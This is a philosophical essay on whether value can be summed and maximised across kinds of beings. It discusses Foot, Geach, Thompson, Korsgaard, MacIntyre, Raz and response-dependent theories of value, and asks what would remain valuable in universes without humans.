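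In Foot's view, the phrase "good state of affairs" gets its meaning from particular virtues, above all benevolence, which aims at the good of others. If riders can rescue either a small group or a large one, benevolence favours the large one. But justice forbids some actions, such as killing one person to prevent several killings, and in those cases the question of whether the killing and its results would together make a "better state of affairs" does not arise. Voorhoeve describes Foot as returning the phrase to its everyday use, for the kinds of things a benevolent person should want. Foot ends by suggesting that there is "simply a blank" where her opponents see the best state of affairs, and notes that Aristotle and John Rawls managed without the idea.

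Samuel Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, gives three replies. People seem to understand the claim that violating someone's rights would produce better results, and many moral dilemmas take that form. One can also raise the puzzle about forbidden actions without mentioning states of affairs, by asking why it is wrong to break a rule once when this would prevent five similar breaches. And if the utilitarian's question were meaningless, it would be hard to explain why it troubles so many people, including Foot.

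Scheffler attributes the appeal of maximising goods to an ordinary principle of rationality. If a goal is desirable and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, it is rational, other things being equal, to choose the better option.

His first reply is persuasive about ordinary dilemmas, where the better results are for people who already exist. It does not follow that anyone has a clear idea of what makes one universe better than another when the two share no inhabitants. The principle of rationality has a similar limit, because it covers how to pursue a goal, not which goal to have. A doctor whose goal is for her patients to recover has no reason to recruit more patients to increase the number of recoveries. Scheffler himself observes that an egoist can satisfy the principle, and he thinks it may not be the whole of rationality.

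Foot's objection therefore still has some force against plans to fill the universe. Someone who creates happy minds in an empty galaxy commits no injustice, so justice does not rule out the comparison. But benevolence is concern for others, and an empty galaxy has no one in it yet. Similarly, a couple who decide against a third child do not lack benevolence, even if the child would have been happy.

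Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that morality is about making people happy, not about making happy people. Shulman and Bostrom reply that, taken strictly, this would leave nobody with a reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Most people would reject that, and so prefer a weaker principle that gives extra weight to those who already exist. A maximiser can accept the weaker principle, because even if each of ten billion existing people counts a thousand times over, together they count for as much as 10^13 others, which is very little compared with 10^30.

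### What a believer in several goods can accept

One can add up value without believing that pleasure is the only good. Sidgwick says that his principle of prudence applies to any view on which a person's good is a sum of parts, and that it has no logical connection with hedonism. In *Utilitarianism*, A. C. Ewing finds hedonistic utilitarianism incredible and notes that philosophers call forms that recognise goods other than pleasure "ideal utilitarianism".

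Sidgwick challenged pluralists, who value truth and beauty as well as pleasure, to say how much of either is worth a given amount of pain, because a total can't be maximised if its parts have no common measure. He found no answer he thought deserved serious consideration. But he allowed very rough estimates in comparing pleasures, so pluralists can reasonably ask for the same allowance when they compare pleasure with knowledge.

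Someone who believes in several goods may still have to maximise only one. Suppose a unit of resources can produce either 1 unit of knowledge or 10 units of pleasure, and a unit of knowledge is worth nine times as much as a unit of pleasure. With 10 units of resources, knowledge alone yields a value of 90, an even split yields 95, and pleasure alone yields 100. If the goods simply add up, total value is greatest when all resources go to the good that yields the most value per unit of resources. Here that good is pleasure, so a pluralist would recommend hedonium, imagined matter that produces as much pleasure as possible and nothing else.

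The result changes if the goods depend on one another. Suppose the value of a life is its knowledge multiplied by its pleasure. Spending everything on pleasure now yields 0 × 100 = 0, while an even split yields 5 × 50 = 250. A pluralist who values lives this way can agree that some states are good in themselves, that it does not matter whose they are, and that the values of whole lives add up. But the pluralist rejects the idea that each good contributes separately to the value of a life, which is the assumption behind mass-producing a single good. The pluralist would still want as many rich and balanced lives as possible, and would not object if none of them were human.

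## Goodness as relative to a kind of living thing

A pluralist who wants as many rich and balanced lives as possible still measures every life on one scale, so an owl's life and a person's can be added together. Some philosophers influenced by Aristotle deny that such a scale exists. They think nobody can judge how good sharp hearing or high intelligence is without knowing what kind of creature has it.

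### Why "good" may need a noun

In *Good and Evil*, Peter Geach (1956) starts from the grammatical claim that "good" always works like "big", which cannot be separated from the noun it describes. If something is a red book, it follows that it is a book and that it is red. "Big flea" cannot be split in this way, or a big flea would be a big animal, since every flea is an animal. Similarly, if Geach can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. But two people could not discover that it is a good car by one finding out that it is a car and the other that it is good.

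The noun that "good" modifies sets the standard, so what makes a knife good would not make a stomach good. Geach denied that this makes "good" ambiguous, and compared it with "the square of". The square of 2 is twice 2 and the square of 3 is three times 3. The multiplier changes with the number, but the phrase has one meaning and each number has a definite square.

Moore said that pleasure is good, with no noun to set a standard, and Geach doubted that philosophers who use "good" this way had given it any meaning. Nouns like "thing" and "event" are too general to set a standard. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted divine worship, but Geach considered it senseless to ask whether it was a good event. Moore's question about which of two uninhabited worlds is better may be senseless for the same reason.

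The grammar of "good" does not show that goodness cannot be compared across kinds. "Big" also needs a noun, yet a small elephant is still bigger than a big flea, because both have a length in centimetres. Someone might similarly claim that a mediocre human life is better than an excellent flea's. To rule this out, Geach would have to show that goodness cannot be measured on a common scale as size can. "World" is also a noun, and near the end of the article Geach remarks that people should expect "a good world" from a good Creator. If that phrase makes sense, a maximiser can reasonably say that a world with more pleasure in it is better.

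### What sets the standard for living things

People make knives for cutting, so a good knife is one that cuts well. Aristotle looked for a similar standard for human beings. In the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observed that a flute-player has a characteristic activity, or function, and that a good flute-player does it well. Eyes, hands and feet have functions too, so he thought a human being as a whole must have one. He identified it as activity involving reason, because plants also stay alive, and horses and oxen also perceive. He concluded that the human good is to carry on such activity well throughout a complete life.

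Several of these steps are doubtful. An eye has a function because it serves the body, but it isn't obvious that the whole person serves anything in the same way. Some activities peculiar to humans, such as tax fraud, are bad, so being peculiar to humans doesn't make an activity good.

Modern Aristotelians rely less on what is unique to a species and more on how its members live. Michael Thompson, in *The Representation of Life*, examines the sort of sentence narrators use in nature documentaries, such as "the female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs" or "the wolf hunts in packs". Together, such sentences describe a **life-form**, the way a kind of creature characteristically lives. They are not descriptions of one animal or statistical claims. "The mayfly breeds shortly before dying" is true even though most mayflies die long before they can breed.

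Thompson argues that nobody can recognise something as alive without relying on some idea of its life-form. When a bacterium divides, it is reproducing. When a cell in a person's skin divides, the person is growing or healing. To know which of these is happening, an observer has to know what kind of creature it is happening in. The same descriptions supply a standard:

1. The cat has four legs.
2. This cat does not have four legs.
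3. So this cat is defective in that respect.

The conclusion would not follow from a fact about averages. If most cats in a town are black, a white one is unusual, but nothing is wrong with it.

Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) applies this reasoning to character. She counts only features that play a part in the creature's life, so an oak with weak roots is defective, but a blue tit without the blue patch on its head need not be. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command*, a web commentary, notes that she also calls a free-riding wolf defective, and that the philosopher R. M. Hare had resisted such deductions. Human beings need to be able to trust promises. Elizabeth Anscombe had pointed out that you can make a man fall over by pushing him, but you can't usefully push his hand to make it write a letter. If promises did not bind people, they would have trouble getting each other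 to do most of what they need. Foot concludes that someone who breaks promises lightly has a defect of the will, much as a cat born blind has a defect of sight.

### Keener hearing in an owl and a human

A barn owl hunts at night largely by ear. To hear a vole rustling 20 metres away instead of the usual 10, an owl would need ears four times as sensitive, because sound that spreads in all directions has a quarter of the intensity at twice the distance. It could then listen for prey over about 1,260 square metres of ground from one perch, instead of 310. This would be a great advantage to an owl with chicks to feed, but hearing even farther would bring no further benefit once the voles were so distant that they would be gone before the owl arrived.

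A woman in a city flat who acquired equally sensitive ears would hear the lift motor and her neighbours' arguments, and would probably sleep badly. She uses her hearing mostly for conversation, where it helps more to be able to follow one voice among several and to tell "pat" from "bat". Her ordinary ears are perfectly good ones for a human being, whereas an owl that heard no better might go hungry. (If she were a keen birdwatcher she might welcome the change, so the individual's own life matters as well as the life of her species.)

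On Foot's and Thompson's view, more intelligence or strength, like better hearing, is good when it helps a creature live well as the kind of creature it is. For example, an ant that stopped to work out for itself whether each trail was worth following would probably be a worse ant.

But hearing is useful mainly as a means, and no maximiser denies that the same means can help one creature and hinder another. Someone who thinks understanding has final value will say that, unlike hearing, it is good mainly for its own sake. To answer this, a follower of Foot has to show that understanding can be good only by the standard of its place in some creature's way of living. Geach's point about grammar does not show this. Foot and Thompson explain one familiar kind of goodness well, but there may be others.

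### Kraut and Korsgaard on what is good for someone

In *Against Absolute Goodness*, Richard Kraut (2011) attacks the main rival view. He argues that nobody should value anything on the grounds that it is good absolutely, because such goodness gives people no reason to do anything and may not exist at all. Arpaly (2013), in a review of the book, explains that Kraut does not mean that everything is subjective or that Hitler was not morally hideous.

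Kraut keeps the idea of what is good for someone. On his view, the benefit to the patient is reason enough for a dentist to relieve a toothache, and the dentist need not add that the universe now contains less pain. Kraut also opposes trying to fill the universe with value. *What Is Good and Why*, a review of his earlier book of the same name, reports that he objects to measuring value on a single scale and to the view that the proper response to value is to maximise it.

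Reasons of this sort can make other kinds of goodness look unnecessary too. Arpaly's review gives the example of a play whose credible dialogue and well-rounded characters are reasons to see it. It would be strange to add "and it's also a good play" as a further reason. Kraut replies that categories such as "a good play" are very useful in people's reasoning. A maximiser could say the same of absolute goodness, which would be useful for comparing futures that have no inhabitants in common.

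Christine Korsgaard argues that all value is "tethered", meaning that everything good must be good for someone and everything important must be important to someone (Korsgaard 2022, *Précis of fellow creatures*, a summary of her 2018 book). *Fellow Creatures*, a review of the book, illustrates this with coffee, which matters because it matters to humans, and acorns, which matter because they matter to squirrels.

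Her theory of what is good for a creature comes from Aristotle. An organism's function is to survive and reproduce, and whatever helps it function well is functionally good for it. Final goods came into the world with animals, because animals aim their actions at what is functionally good for them. Only a creature with a conscious self has a final good, and that good is its own well-functioning.

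Korsgaard's view is narrower than Foot's. Foot can call an oak with weak roots defective whether or not it matters to anyone, but for Korsgaard an oak has no final good, and nothing matters to it. She also goes further than Kraut, because she thinks people must treat the good of every sentient creature as absolutely valuable. She means that everyone can recognise it as good, even though it still depends on the creature. She argues that people take their own good to be worth pursuing simply because things can go well or badly for them. The same is true of other animals, so consistency requires people to regard the good of animals in the same way.

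Peter Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, doubts that this follows. People can see that they would want something similar in another person's position, and can approve of anyone in that position pursuing it, without valuing that person's goal themselves. A chess player can understand why her opponent wants to win without wanting her opponent to win. If Godfrey-Smith is right, each creature has its own good, but tethering gives other creatures no reason to care about it.

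### The wolf that asks why

In "Two Sorts of Naturalism", the philosopher John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires the power to reason. It knows that wolves hunt in packs and need to cooperate. But it can now consider idling through the hunt and still taking its share of the meat, and it can ask why it should do what wolves do. The fact that wolves in general need to cooperate doesn't settle the question, because a particular wolf may get on very well without cooperating, just as a particular human may have 28 teeth even though humans have 32.

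Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, quote McDowell's conclusion that reason "enables and even obliges us to step back" from the nature of our species. Telling the idle wolf that it is defective doesn't help. In one of their examples, someone says without contradiction that a batch of land mines is defective and that this is how land mines should be. *How to Be an Ethical Naturalist*, a chapter in a collection on Foot, raises the related difficulty that a theory stressing objective norms of the species fails to show how those norms guide anyone who is deciding what to do.

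Hlobil and Nieswandt reply that the critics confuse the question of what reason someone has to act with the question of why it counts as a reason. If a friend helped you to get a job, that is your reason to thank him. The human life-form explains why such help is a reason for gratitude, but it isn't a further reason that you have to consider. Foot therefore doesn't need the premise that people ought to be good specimens of humanity. If someone agrees that there is conclusive reason to do something but still asks why she should do it, she is asking for a reason to act on reasons, which nobody can supply.

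This argument answers a wolf that admits the pack's needs are a reason to help and then asks for something more, but it is less effective against one that doubts they are a reason at all. Thompson accepts that people's confidence in justice must, at a certain level, be groundless. He thinks humans know from the inside that justice gives them reasons, because reasoning this way is part of what makes them the kind of creature they are.

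Nobody has inside knowledge of a kind that does not exist yet. An engineer choosing between two designs for a new kind of mind cannot use the standards of either kind to decide, since each mind could be a good example of its own kind. The engineer has to rely on human reasons, such as concern for the beings who would have to live with the choice.

### Whether biology supplies the norms

Evolutionary biologists often explain a trait by how it helped ancestors reproduce, and such a trait may not be admirable. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs already there. If "the male lion kills his rivals' cubs" describes how lions live, a gentle male seems defective. People might accept this about lions, but few would accept the same inference about humans if it turned out that violence against strangers had played a similar part in human life. Foot can plausibly answer that the human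 good includes much more than survival and reproduction, but then biology no longer supplies the standard.

Tim Lewens, a philosopher of biology, objected in 2020 that nothing seems to determine which statements about a life-form are true. For example, neither averages nor evolutionary history can settle whether the human being lives to 60 or to 110, because Thompson's statements are not about averages or the past.

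One possible reply is that hard cases don't undermine the easy ones. Human beings have one heart, whose function is to pump blood, however hearts came about. A natural standard can also be a range, so that someone who dies at 85 and someone who dies at 95 have both had a full human lifespan. This reply is good for hearts and lifespans, but it weakens what Aristotelians can say about intelligence. If anyone within the ordinary range is sound, the standard does not determine whether it would be better to be twice as clever. Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, argues that knowledge of the human life-form does not come from observation alone, and Martha Nussbaum looks for human nature in what people find indispensable when they reflect on their lives. Aristotelians might be able to say more about intelligence with either approach than with biology, but they would then be relying on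 values that people already hold.

### Kinds that are not human

Being unable to see a tomato ripening is a defect in a person but not in a cat. Thompson expects practical reason to vary between kinds in the same way. He sees no reason why there could not be animals that reason only about how to reach goals set by their appetites. Justice would not be a reason for these animals to do anything, and they would not be defective for ignoring it. Posthumans with a settled way of life could also have their own standards, by which being able to remember only 80 years might count as a serious disability.

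Machines are a harder case. Thompson distinguishes living things from artefacts, whose standards depend on what people think about them. A carburettor is for mixing air and fuel because engineers designed it for that and use it that way. A beetle has its own way of living even if nobody has discovered it. A machine that sorts parcels is therefore good or bad by its makers' standard. Machines that repaired themselves and built their own successors for thousands of years might, like the beetle, have a standard that doesn't depend on what people think.

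Thompson claims that an exact physical duplicate of a person, formed by accident, would not be alive because it would belong to no life-form. On his view it would have no ears to hear with, and he suggests that even twenty years of existence would not give it a life-form. This is hard to believe, because if the duplicate screamed when someone burned it, most people would think that something bad was happening to it, whatever its origins.

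Korsgaard asks whether there is a conscious self for whom things can go well or badly. This test seems closer to what matters here, and a machine might pass it. The rest of her theory fits machines less easily. She takes a creature's good to be functioning well, which for an organism means surviving and reproducing, and a conscious machine might care about neither.

### No common scale, and what that leaves open

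Korsgaard denies that it makes sense to call humans superior to other animals, or to call human lives better than theirs. Animals do not fall short of moral standards, because those standards do not apply to them. Music and science are not good for creatures that cannot appreciate them, so a cow's life is no worse for lacking them. By the same reasoning, posthumans could not call human lives worse than their own for lacking pleasures that humans cannot feel.

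If this is right, a maximiser cannot compare different kinds by value per unit of resources, because that calculation needs a single unit of value for all of them. An owl's score of 8 for living well as an owl cannot be compared with a woman's score of 5 for living well as a human, just as eight goals in football cannot be compared with five wins at chess. Limiting the count to a single kind helps the maximiser little. The goodness of a knife is no reason to make a thousand knives, and on Korsgaard's view the goods of separate creatures cannot be added together, even within a species.

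Many people will find it unacceptable that, on this view, a universe containing only contented oysters is no worse than one full of people, whales and elephants. The view also makes it difficult to explain why a rescuer who can save either one dog or a thousand similar dogs should save the thousand. Anyone who is sure that the oyster universe is worse, or that the rescuer should save the thousand, has some reason to think that there is a common scale, even if it is hard to apply.

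The view gives no more support to those who expect a universe without humans to be worth little or nothing. An owl's hearing is good for the owl even though humans do not hunt voles in the dark, and a posthuman's knowledge could likewise be good for the posthuman. Calling everything in such a universe worthless scores it zero on the scale that Korsgaard rejects. If all value is tethered, whether anything in the universe has value depends on whether the universe contains anyone, human or not, for whom things can be good.

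## Goods that exist only within social practices

The ancient Romans could not play chess because the game did not yet exist, so their inability was not a defect. The standards for playing chess well come from the game and its players, and a biologist would never find them by studying the human life-form. Some philosophers think that many of the best things in human lives also depend on a shared activity with a history.

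### Chess for sweets and chess for its own sake

The best-known account of such goods comes from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue*. *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an extract from the book, defines a **practice** as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people achieve goods that belong to the activity, and over time they extend their abilities and their ideas of what is worth aiming at. Chess, farming, architecture, physics and family life are practices, but planting turnips and laying bricks are only skills that farmers and builders need.

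MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn it but badly wants sweets. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of sweets for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as only the sweets matter, the child has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. MacIntyre hopes the child will eventually care about the analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity that chess demands. If the child cheats after that, the loss is the child's own.

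In MacIntyre's example, a child plays chess to earn sweets. The sweets are an external good, as are the money, status and power that adults may gain from chess, because there are always other ways to get them. An **internal good** of chess can be had only by playing chess or a very similar game. People can describe it only in terms of such games, and MacIntyre thinks they can recognise it only by taking part.

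External goods always belong to somebody, and usually the more one person has, the less there is for others. MacIntyre thinks that this is necessarily true of power and fame. But when W. G. Grace found a new way of batting, everyone who cared about cricket was better off. (MacIntyre does not look down on external goods. He thinks nobody can despise them altogether without some hypocrisy, and chess clubs and hospitals need money to keep chess and medicine going.)

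### Why there is no other way to make them

Suppose an enthusiast wants the universe to contain as much as possible of what the child came to love. He could print a trillion records of brilliant games, but nobody would have thought of the moves. He could stimulate people's brains to produce the thrill of finding a winning sacrifice, but people who had never seen a chessboard would not have found a sacrifice. The records and the thrill often accompany the good of playing chess well, but producing them this way would not produce that good. This is a case of claim (b), that the good cannot exist at all outside a certain setting.

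A hedonist will answer that only the thrill was valuable. MacIntyre's account does not refute this, but it explains why most serious players would be dismayed to learn that their opponents had been losing on purpose. An implant that taught someone chess overnight would be different, because she would enter the practice sooner but still have to play.

MacIntyre holds that excellence in painting has to be understood historically, as progress towards and beyond earlier kinds of excellence. Copying an achievement therefore often does not produce a second one. J. M. W. Turner transformed the painting of the sea, and 10,000 perfect copies of one of his pictures would let more people enjoy it, but they would not transform the painting of the sea again.

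The goals of a practice change too. Medieval painters made icons of saints, and it did not matter whether an icon of St Peter looked like him. Some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters recorded the faces of particular people, and MacIntyre thinks Rembrandt combined the two approaches in a kind of portrait nobody could have conceived of before. An engineer in 1300 who set out to fill a galaxy with the best possible paintings would have filled it with icons. He could not have specified Rembrandt's portraits, because nobody yet had the standards by which they are good.

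MacIntyre's account is a serious problem for anyone who wants to fix the goal in advance and then produce as much as possible. It is less serious for a maximiser who leaves the goal open, for example by founding a billion art schools, because the account allows internal goods to increase as long as they do so through people taking part in the practice.

### How a value comes into existence

In his lectures *The Practice of Value*, Joseph Raz (2001) offers a more general theory. His special thesis is that some values exist only if social practices sustain them or once did. His general thesis is that, with some exceptions, all other values depend on these.

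People can sustain a value without understanding it, as long as they behave roughly as they would if they were aware of the value, and do so because they openly believe it is worthwhile to behave this way. Villagers who sing in harmony every spring to please a rain god may sustain the value of choral singing, even if there is no such god.

Raz's argument for the special thesis is easiest to follow with one of his own examples, opera:

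1. Opera began at a particular period, and social practices made it possible.
2. Nobody understands what an opera is without some idea of what makes one good, such as words and music that enrich each other.
3. The standards of excellence in opera are therefore part of what opera is.
4. So those standards came into existence with opera and depend on the same practices.

He finds it hard to believe that Joseph Haydn, in transforming the string quartet, discovered a form of excellence that had always existed unnoticed.

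Raz argues that the excellence of string quartets did not exist before the practice of making them. A value exists only if something could have it, he says, and nothing could be a good quartet until people knew something about making quartets. He accepts that mountains were beautiful before anyone had the concepts needed to appreciate them. A critic could say that the excellence of quartets also existed already, and that the practice only gave people access to it. Someone who thinks of values as timeless will probably reject Raz's premise about when values exist. But both sides accept that nobody could enjoy a quartet without the practice, so their disagreement makes little difference to where such goods can be enjoyed.

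Raz thinks a value that needs a practice to begin can outlast that practice. The performances and festivals that gave rise to Greek tragedy ended long ago, but its forms of excellence still exist, and people can learn about them from records. Once a value exists, it applies everywhere. If everyone gave up chess tomorrow, a brilliant game from 1851 would still be brilliant, though nobody would enjoy the goods of playing.

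Raz also thinks that values have no point without valuers, beings who can appreciate them. A novel that nobody will ever read may be good, but its goodness is unfulfilled. The same would be true of a perfect archive of every opera in a universe with no one to listen to it. Raz's reasons differ from Midgley's, but his conclusion is similar to her view that storing things cannot be an end in itself.

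Charles Taylor similarly argued in "Irreducibly Social Goods" (1990) that the value of some goods is not the sum of their value to each individual. A flood barrier's value can be added up this way, household by household, even though it protects the whole town at once. But two friends value their friendship partly because they both understand how much it matters to them, and neither can have that shared understanding alone. A shared culture is also more than a means to the goods it makes possible, because nobody can understand those goods apart from it. If Taylor is right, adding up the good in each individual life leaves something out. A maximiser could include an extra term for what people share, much as Moore added *c* for the combination of two parts, but would then have to count friendships and societies as well as individuals.

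### What the theory exempts

Raz allows four exceptions to the special thesis.

| Value that needs no practice to exist | How it may still depend on practices |
|---|---|
| Pure sensory and perceptual pleasure | It becomes an important part of a life only as part of cultural values |
| The beauty of nature | People mostly need a culture to appreciate it |
| Many enabling values, such as freedom | Their point is to make other valuable things possible, many of which need practices |
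| The value of people and other valuers | What is special about valuers is that they can engage with values, many of which need practices |

Raz's exemption for pleasure matters most to the dispute about filling the universe. The pleasant warmth of a bath doesn't depend on a tradition of bathing, so his theory gives no reason to think that hedonium would be worthless. MacIntyre (2008) allows a similar exception in *What More Needs to Be Said?*, accepting Russell Keat's criticism that some goods, including friendship and some bodily pleasures, are neither internal nor external to practices.

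Raz says that purely sensory pleasures are momentary and give meaning to someone's life only when they belong to something larger. The taste of lamb, for instance, may matter a great deal as part of a family's Easter lunch. This is plausible, but a hedonist who wants the most pleasure does not need each pleasure to give life meaning, and Raz grants that these pleasures have some value even when they do not.

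Unlike goods that exist only within social practices, freedom can exist without one, because people can be free without anyone realising it. But the point of freedom is to let people pursue other worthwhile things. If power is valuable in the same way, a universe with power but nothing worth doing with it would be pointless.

### Relativism and evil practices

According to a review in The New York Review of Books, a later book showed that it was a serious error to take MacIntyre for a cultural relativist, though readers of *After Virtue* could easily have done so. If goods depend on practices, every society's practices may seem good by its own standards and beyond criticism from outside. MacIntyre followed *After Virtue* with two books on the part traditions play in judgements about truth and falsity, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*.

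By 2008 MacIntyre thought he had explained himself badly in *After Virtue* because he had wanted to avoid metaphysics. His considered view is that human beings have a natural end, which they must develop towards to be complete, and that questions about how to act have true answers only because of this. This gives him a standard outside any particular practice, but it again raises the difficulty of saying what that natural standard is and how anyone could know it, which Foot and Thompson also face.

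Raz's account of value doesn't rely on a natural end. He thinks certain values can't exist without a practice, but the practice never proves that what people value is good. People have to settle that by ordinary argument, using everything they know. Flowers make a suitable birthday present partly because other people think so, but nobody says lilies are beautiful because other people think so.

Raz also denies that different standards must contradict each other. Features that make a Byzantine church good might spoil a Gothic one, and both churches can be excellent. Like Geach, Raz thinks that people judge a thing as a member of a kind, but he allows that they can then call it good without qualification. He adds that it is often impossible to rank works of different kinds. A maximiser who accepts all this can say that both churches add value to the world, but will often have no common unit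 for deciding which to build.

Evil practices are a harder test for MacIntyre, who initially defines virtues as the qualities people need to achieve the internal goods of practices. Elizabeth Frazer and Nicola Lacey objected in *MacIntyre, feminism and the concept of practice* (1994) that this seems to make practices good by definition, so that taking part wholeheartedly in an evil one would be virtuous. In *Of surprise parties and evil practices* (2010), Amod Lele suggests that being good at torture might be corrupting. He also wonders whether he would want to become a better liar, even if that helped him organise his fiancée's birthday party.

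In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre replies that torture is probably not a practice in his sense, but that some practices may be evil. People can criticise those practices by appealing to a virtue such as justice, because practices are only the first stage of his account of virtue. The later stages concern a person's life as a whole and the moral tradition she belongs to. Raz can reply more simply that practices create bad things as well as good ones. For example, the practices that make close friendship possible also make it possible to betray a friend.

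These replies succeed, but they also show that calling a good internal to a practice means only that people must take part in the practice to have it. To judge whether the good is worth having, people have to use standards that do not come from that practice alone.

### Whether the players have to be human

Suppose that long after the last human has died, a society of Dyson's dust clouds discovers the rules of chess. The clouds form clubs, argue about openings and refuse to play known cheats. After 10,000 years they have developed a style of play that no human grandmaster imagined.

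MacIntyre defines a practice in terms of "human activity" and "human powers", so strictly speaking the clouds don't have one. But they meet every other condition, and a cloud that loves the game has the same reason not to cheat as the child did. MacIntyre probably wrote "human" because he had no other players in mind. His later view gives him a better reason to keep the word, because it relies on the natural end of human beings. Yet he says that plants and other animals have ends too, so he could hardly rule out a second kind of rational creature with its own end. It is less clear whether creatures designed and built by someone would have one.

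Raz's theory fits the clouds more easily. He writes that beauty has no point without "people, or other valuers", and the clouds can value things. They would not have to create the excellence of chess, because human players had already done so.

The clouds might also start practices that no human could join. MacIntyre holds that people who lack experience of a practice are not competent to judge its internal goods. A human philosopher would therefore not be competent to call the clouds' music worthless or wonderful, just as someone who had not learned to listen to Bartók's last quartets would not be competent to dismiss them.

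Some practices may need human beings. MacIntyre thinks the great portrait painters learned to reveal in a face what its owner deserved, and Raz mentions that opera gives heightened form to central human experiences. Intelligent clouds without faces or love affairs could study these arts but might be unable to carry them on, because portraits and operas are about human faces and experiences. That would not prevent the clouds from playing chess or doing mathematics.

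MacIntyre thinks that practices are shared and depend on honesty, justice and courage among those who take part. A galaxy-sized mind that played chess only against itself would have nobody to be fair to, and a trillion tiny minds that each felt a flicker of pleasure could not learn the rules. By Shulman and Bostrom's calculations, either arrangement could contain more welfare than the other, depending on how welfare grows with a mind's size, but neither would contain the internal goods of chess. Those goods require a community of players who can learn from one another, whether or not any of them is human.

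## Whether values that come from human responses hold where there are no humans

A society of dust clouds could have the goods of playing chess, but somebody still has to judge whether those goods would be worth anything. A person who calls the clouds' games wonderful or pointless is giving a human reaction. Some philosophers think value itself depends on human reactions, but on most versions of their view, a universe without humans could still contain value.

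### Values and colours

A ripe tomato is red even in a dark cupboard. On an account that goes back to John Locke, it is red because it would look red to people with normal eyesight in good light. The tomato really has this feature, but unlike with its weight, nobody could explain what the feature is without mentioning how things look to someone. Locke called qualities like colour "secondary".

In the 1980s David Wiggins and John McDowell compared values to colours. Wiggins's "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987) pairs features of things with fitting responses, such as being funny with amusement. People use each to refine their idea of the other. A teenager who begins to notice irony finds different remarks amusing, and so acquires a better sense of what is funny. Similarly, something is good if approval is an appropriate response to it. This is circular, because approval is appropriate only if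 the thing is good. Wiggins accepted the circularity because he wanted to show how value and feeling are connected, and did not expect to be able to define value for someone without feelings.

McDowell's "Values and Secondary Qualities" (1985) distinguishes causing a response from meriting one. A tomato merely causes people to see red, whereas something dangerous *merits* fear. A moth that makes a man panic causes fear without meriting it. Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?*, says McDowell takes moral qualities to be "dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents".

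The idea of merit helps answer an objection Elijah Millgram raises in *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*. Anyone can turn a red fence green by painting it, because there is always a gap between an object and its observer. If values were like colours, it should be possible to make a cruel act good by coating it with something that made observers approve. McDowell can reply that the coating would only fool people, since the cruelty underneath would still not merit approval.

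But McDowell then has to explain what merit is. He was replying to J. L. Mackie, who thought that objective values would be too "queer" to exist. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, finds two ways to interpret the reply. On one, values are real but Mackie's argument goes unanswered, while on the other, McDowell answers Mackie but puts the reality of values in doubt. The notion of merit may cause this problem. If facts about what merits approval hold whatever anyone feels, they are as strange as Mackie thought objective values would be, but if they come from human sensibility, they might be different for creatures with a different sensibility.

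David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) defines a value, roughly and without mentioning merit, as anything we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully as possible. Lewis also asked who "we" are, which is the most important question about the definition for universes without humans.

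### Realism and Street's constructivism

Moral realists hold that value does not depend on anyone's responses. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes Julian Savulescu's view that the badness of someone's pain gives us a reason to relieve it, whether or not we disapprove of the pain. Realism suits maximisers, who want a good to have the same value everywhere, but a realist can equally hold that pleasure is good only within a life, and that this would be true even if everyone felt otherwise.

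Sharon Street argued against realism in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. If that influence had nothing to do with independent truths about value, human values could come near those truths only by an extraordinary coincidence. A realist might reply that selection favoured ancestors who could detect these truths. Street thinks it more likely that selection favoured whatever attitudes helped those ancestors reproduce, which is how de Lazari-Radek and Singer explained partiality towards one's own children.

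Street's own view, which she calls constructivism, is that value comes from the standpoint of a creature that already values things. Something is valuable for a creature if its value follows from the creature's own values and the other facts. A woman who values her health, and doesn't know that her boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, has a reason to get it repaired even though she feels no wish to. People can therefore be badly wrong about what is valuable, but only by the standards of their own values. Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torture above everything would have reason to torture people. She also thinks that nothing was valuable before life began.

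### A planet of hives

On an imagined planet, humans never evolved and the only thinking creatures live in vast hives. They love sameness and are happiest when nobody can tell them apart. They have thought carefully about friendship between particular individuals, and it disgusts them. A valley of waterfalls lies beyond the hives, and they find it dull.

Lewis's definition can apply to this planet in two ways:

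- On the local reading, something there is valuable if the creatures who live there would value it under ideal conditions.
- On the fixed reading, it is valuable if we, with the dispositions we actually have, would value it under ideal conditions.

| View | Sameness in the hives | The valley |
|---|---|---|
| Local reading | Valuable | Worthless |
| Fixed reading | Probably worthless in itself | Valuable |
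| Street's constructivism | Valuable from the creatures' standpoint, probably not from ours | Valuable from our standpoint, not from theirs |
| Realism | Depends on facts that nobody's responses settle | Depends on facts that nobody's responses settle |

The fixed reading matches the way people talk about colour. Wiggins remarked in an earlier essay that a postbox is simply red, not "red to human beings", although it counts as red only because there are creatures who see it that way. If everyone's eyes changed so that postboxes looked grey, most people would say that their eyesight had changed, not that the postboxes had.

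On this reading, the standard comes from human beings, but things anywhere can meet it. Similarly, the metre was originally defined as a fraction of the distance from the Earth's pole to its equator, but it can also be used to measure the Moon, which is about 3,500 kilometres across. Things also don't have to resemble human life to meet the standard. Most people who understood the hives would care whether the creatures were happy or miserable, so they would probably see some value in the creatures' contentment even if sameness itself didn't appeal to them.

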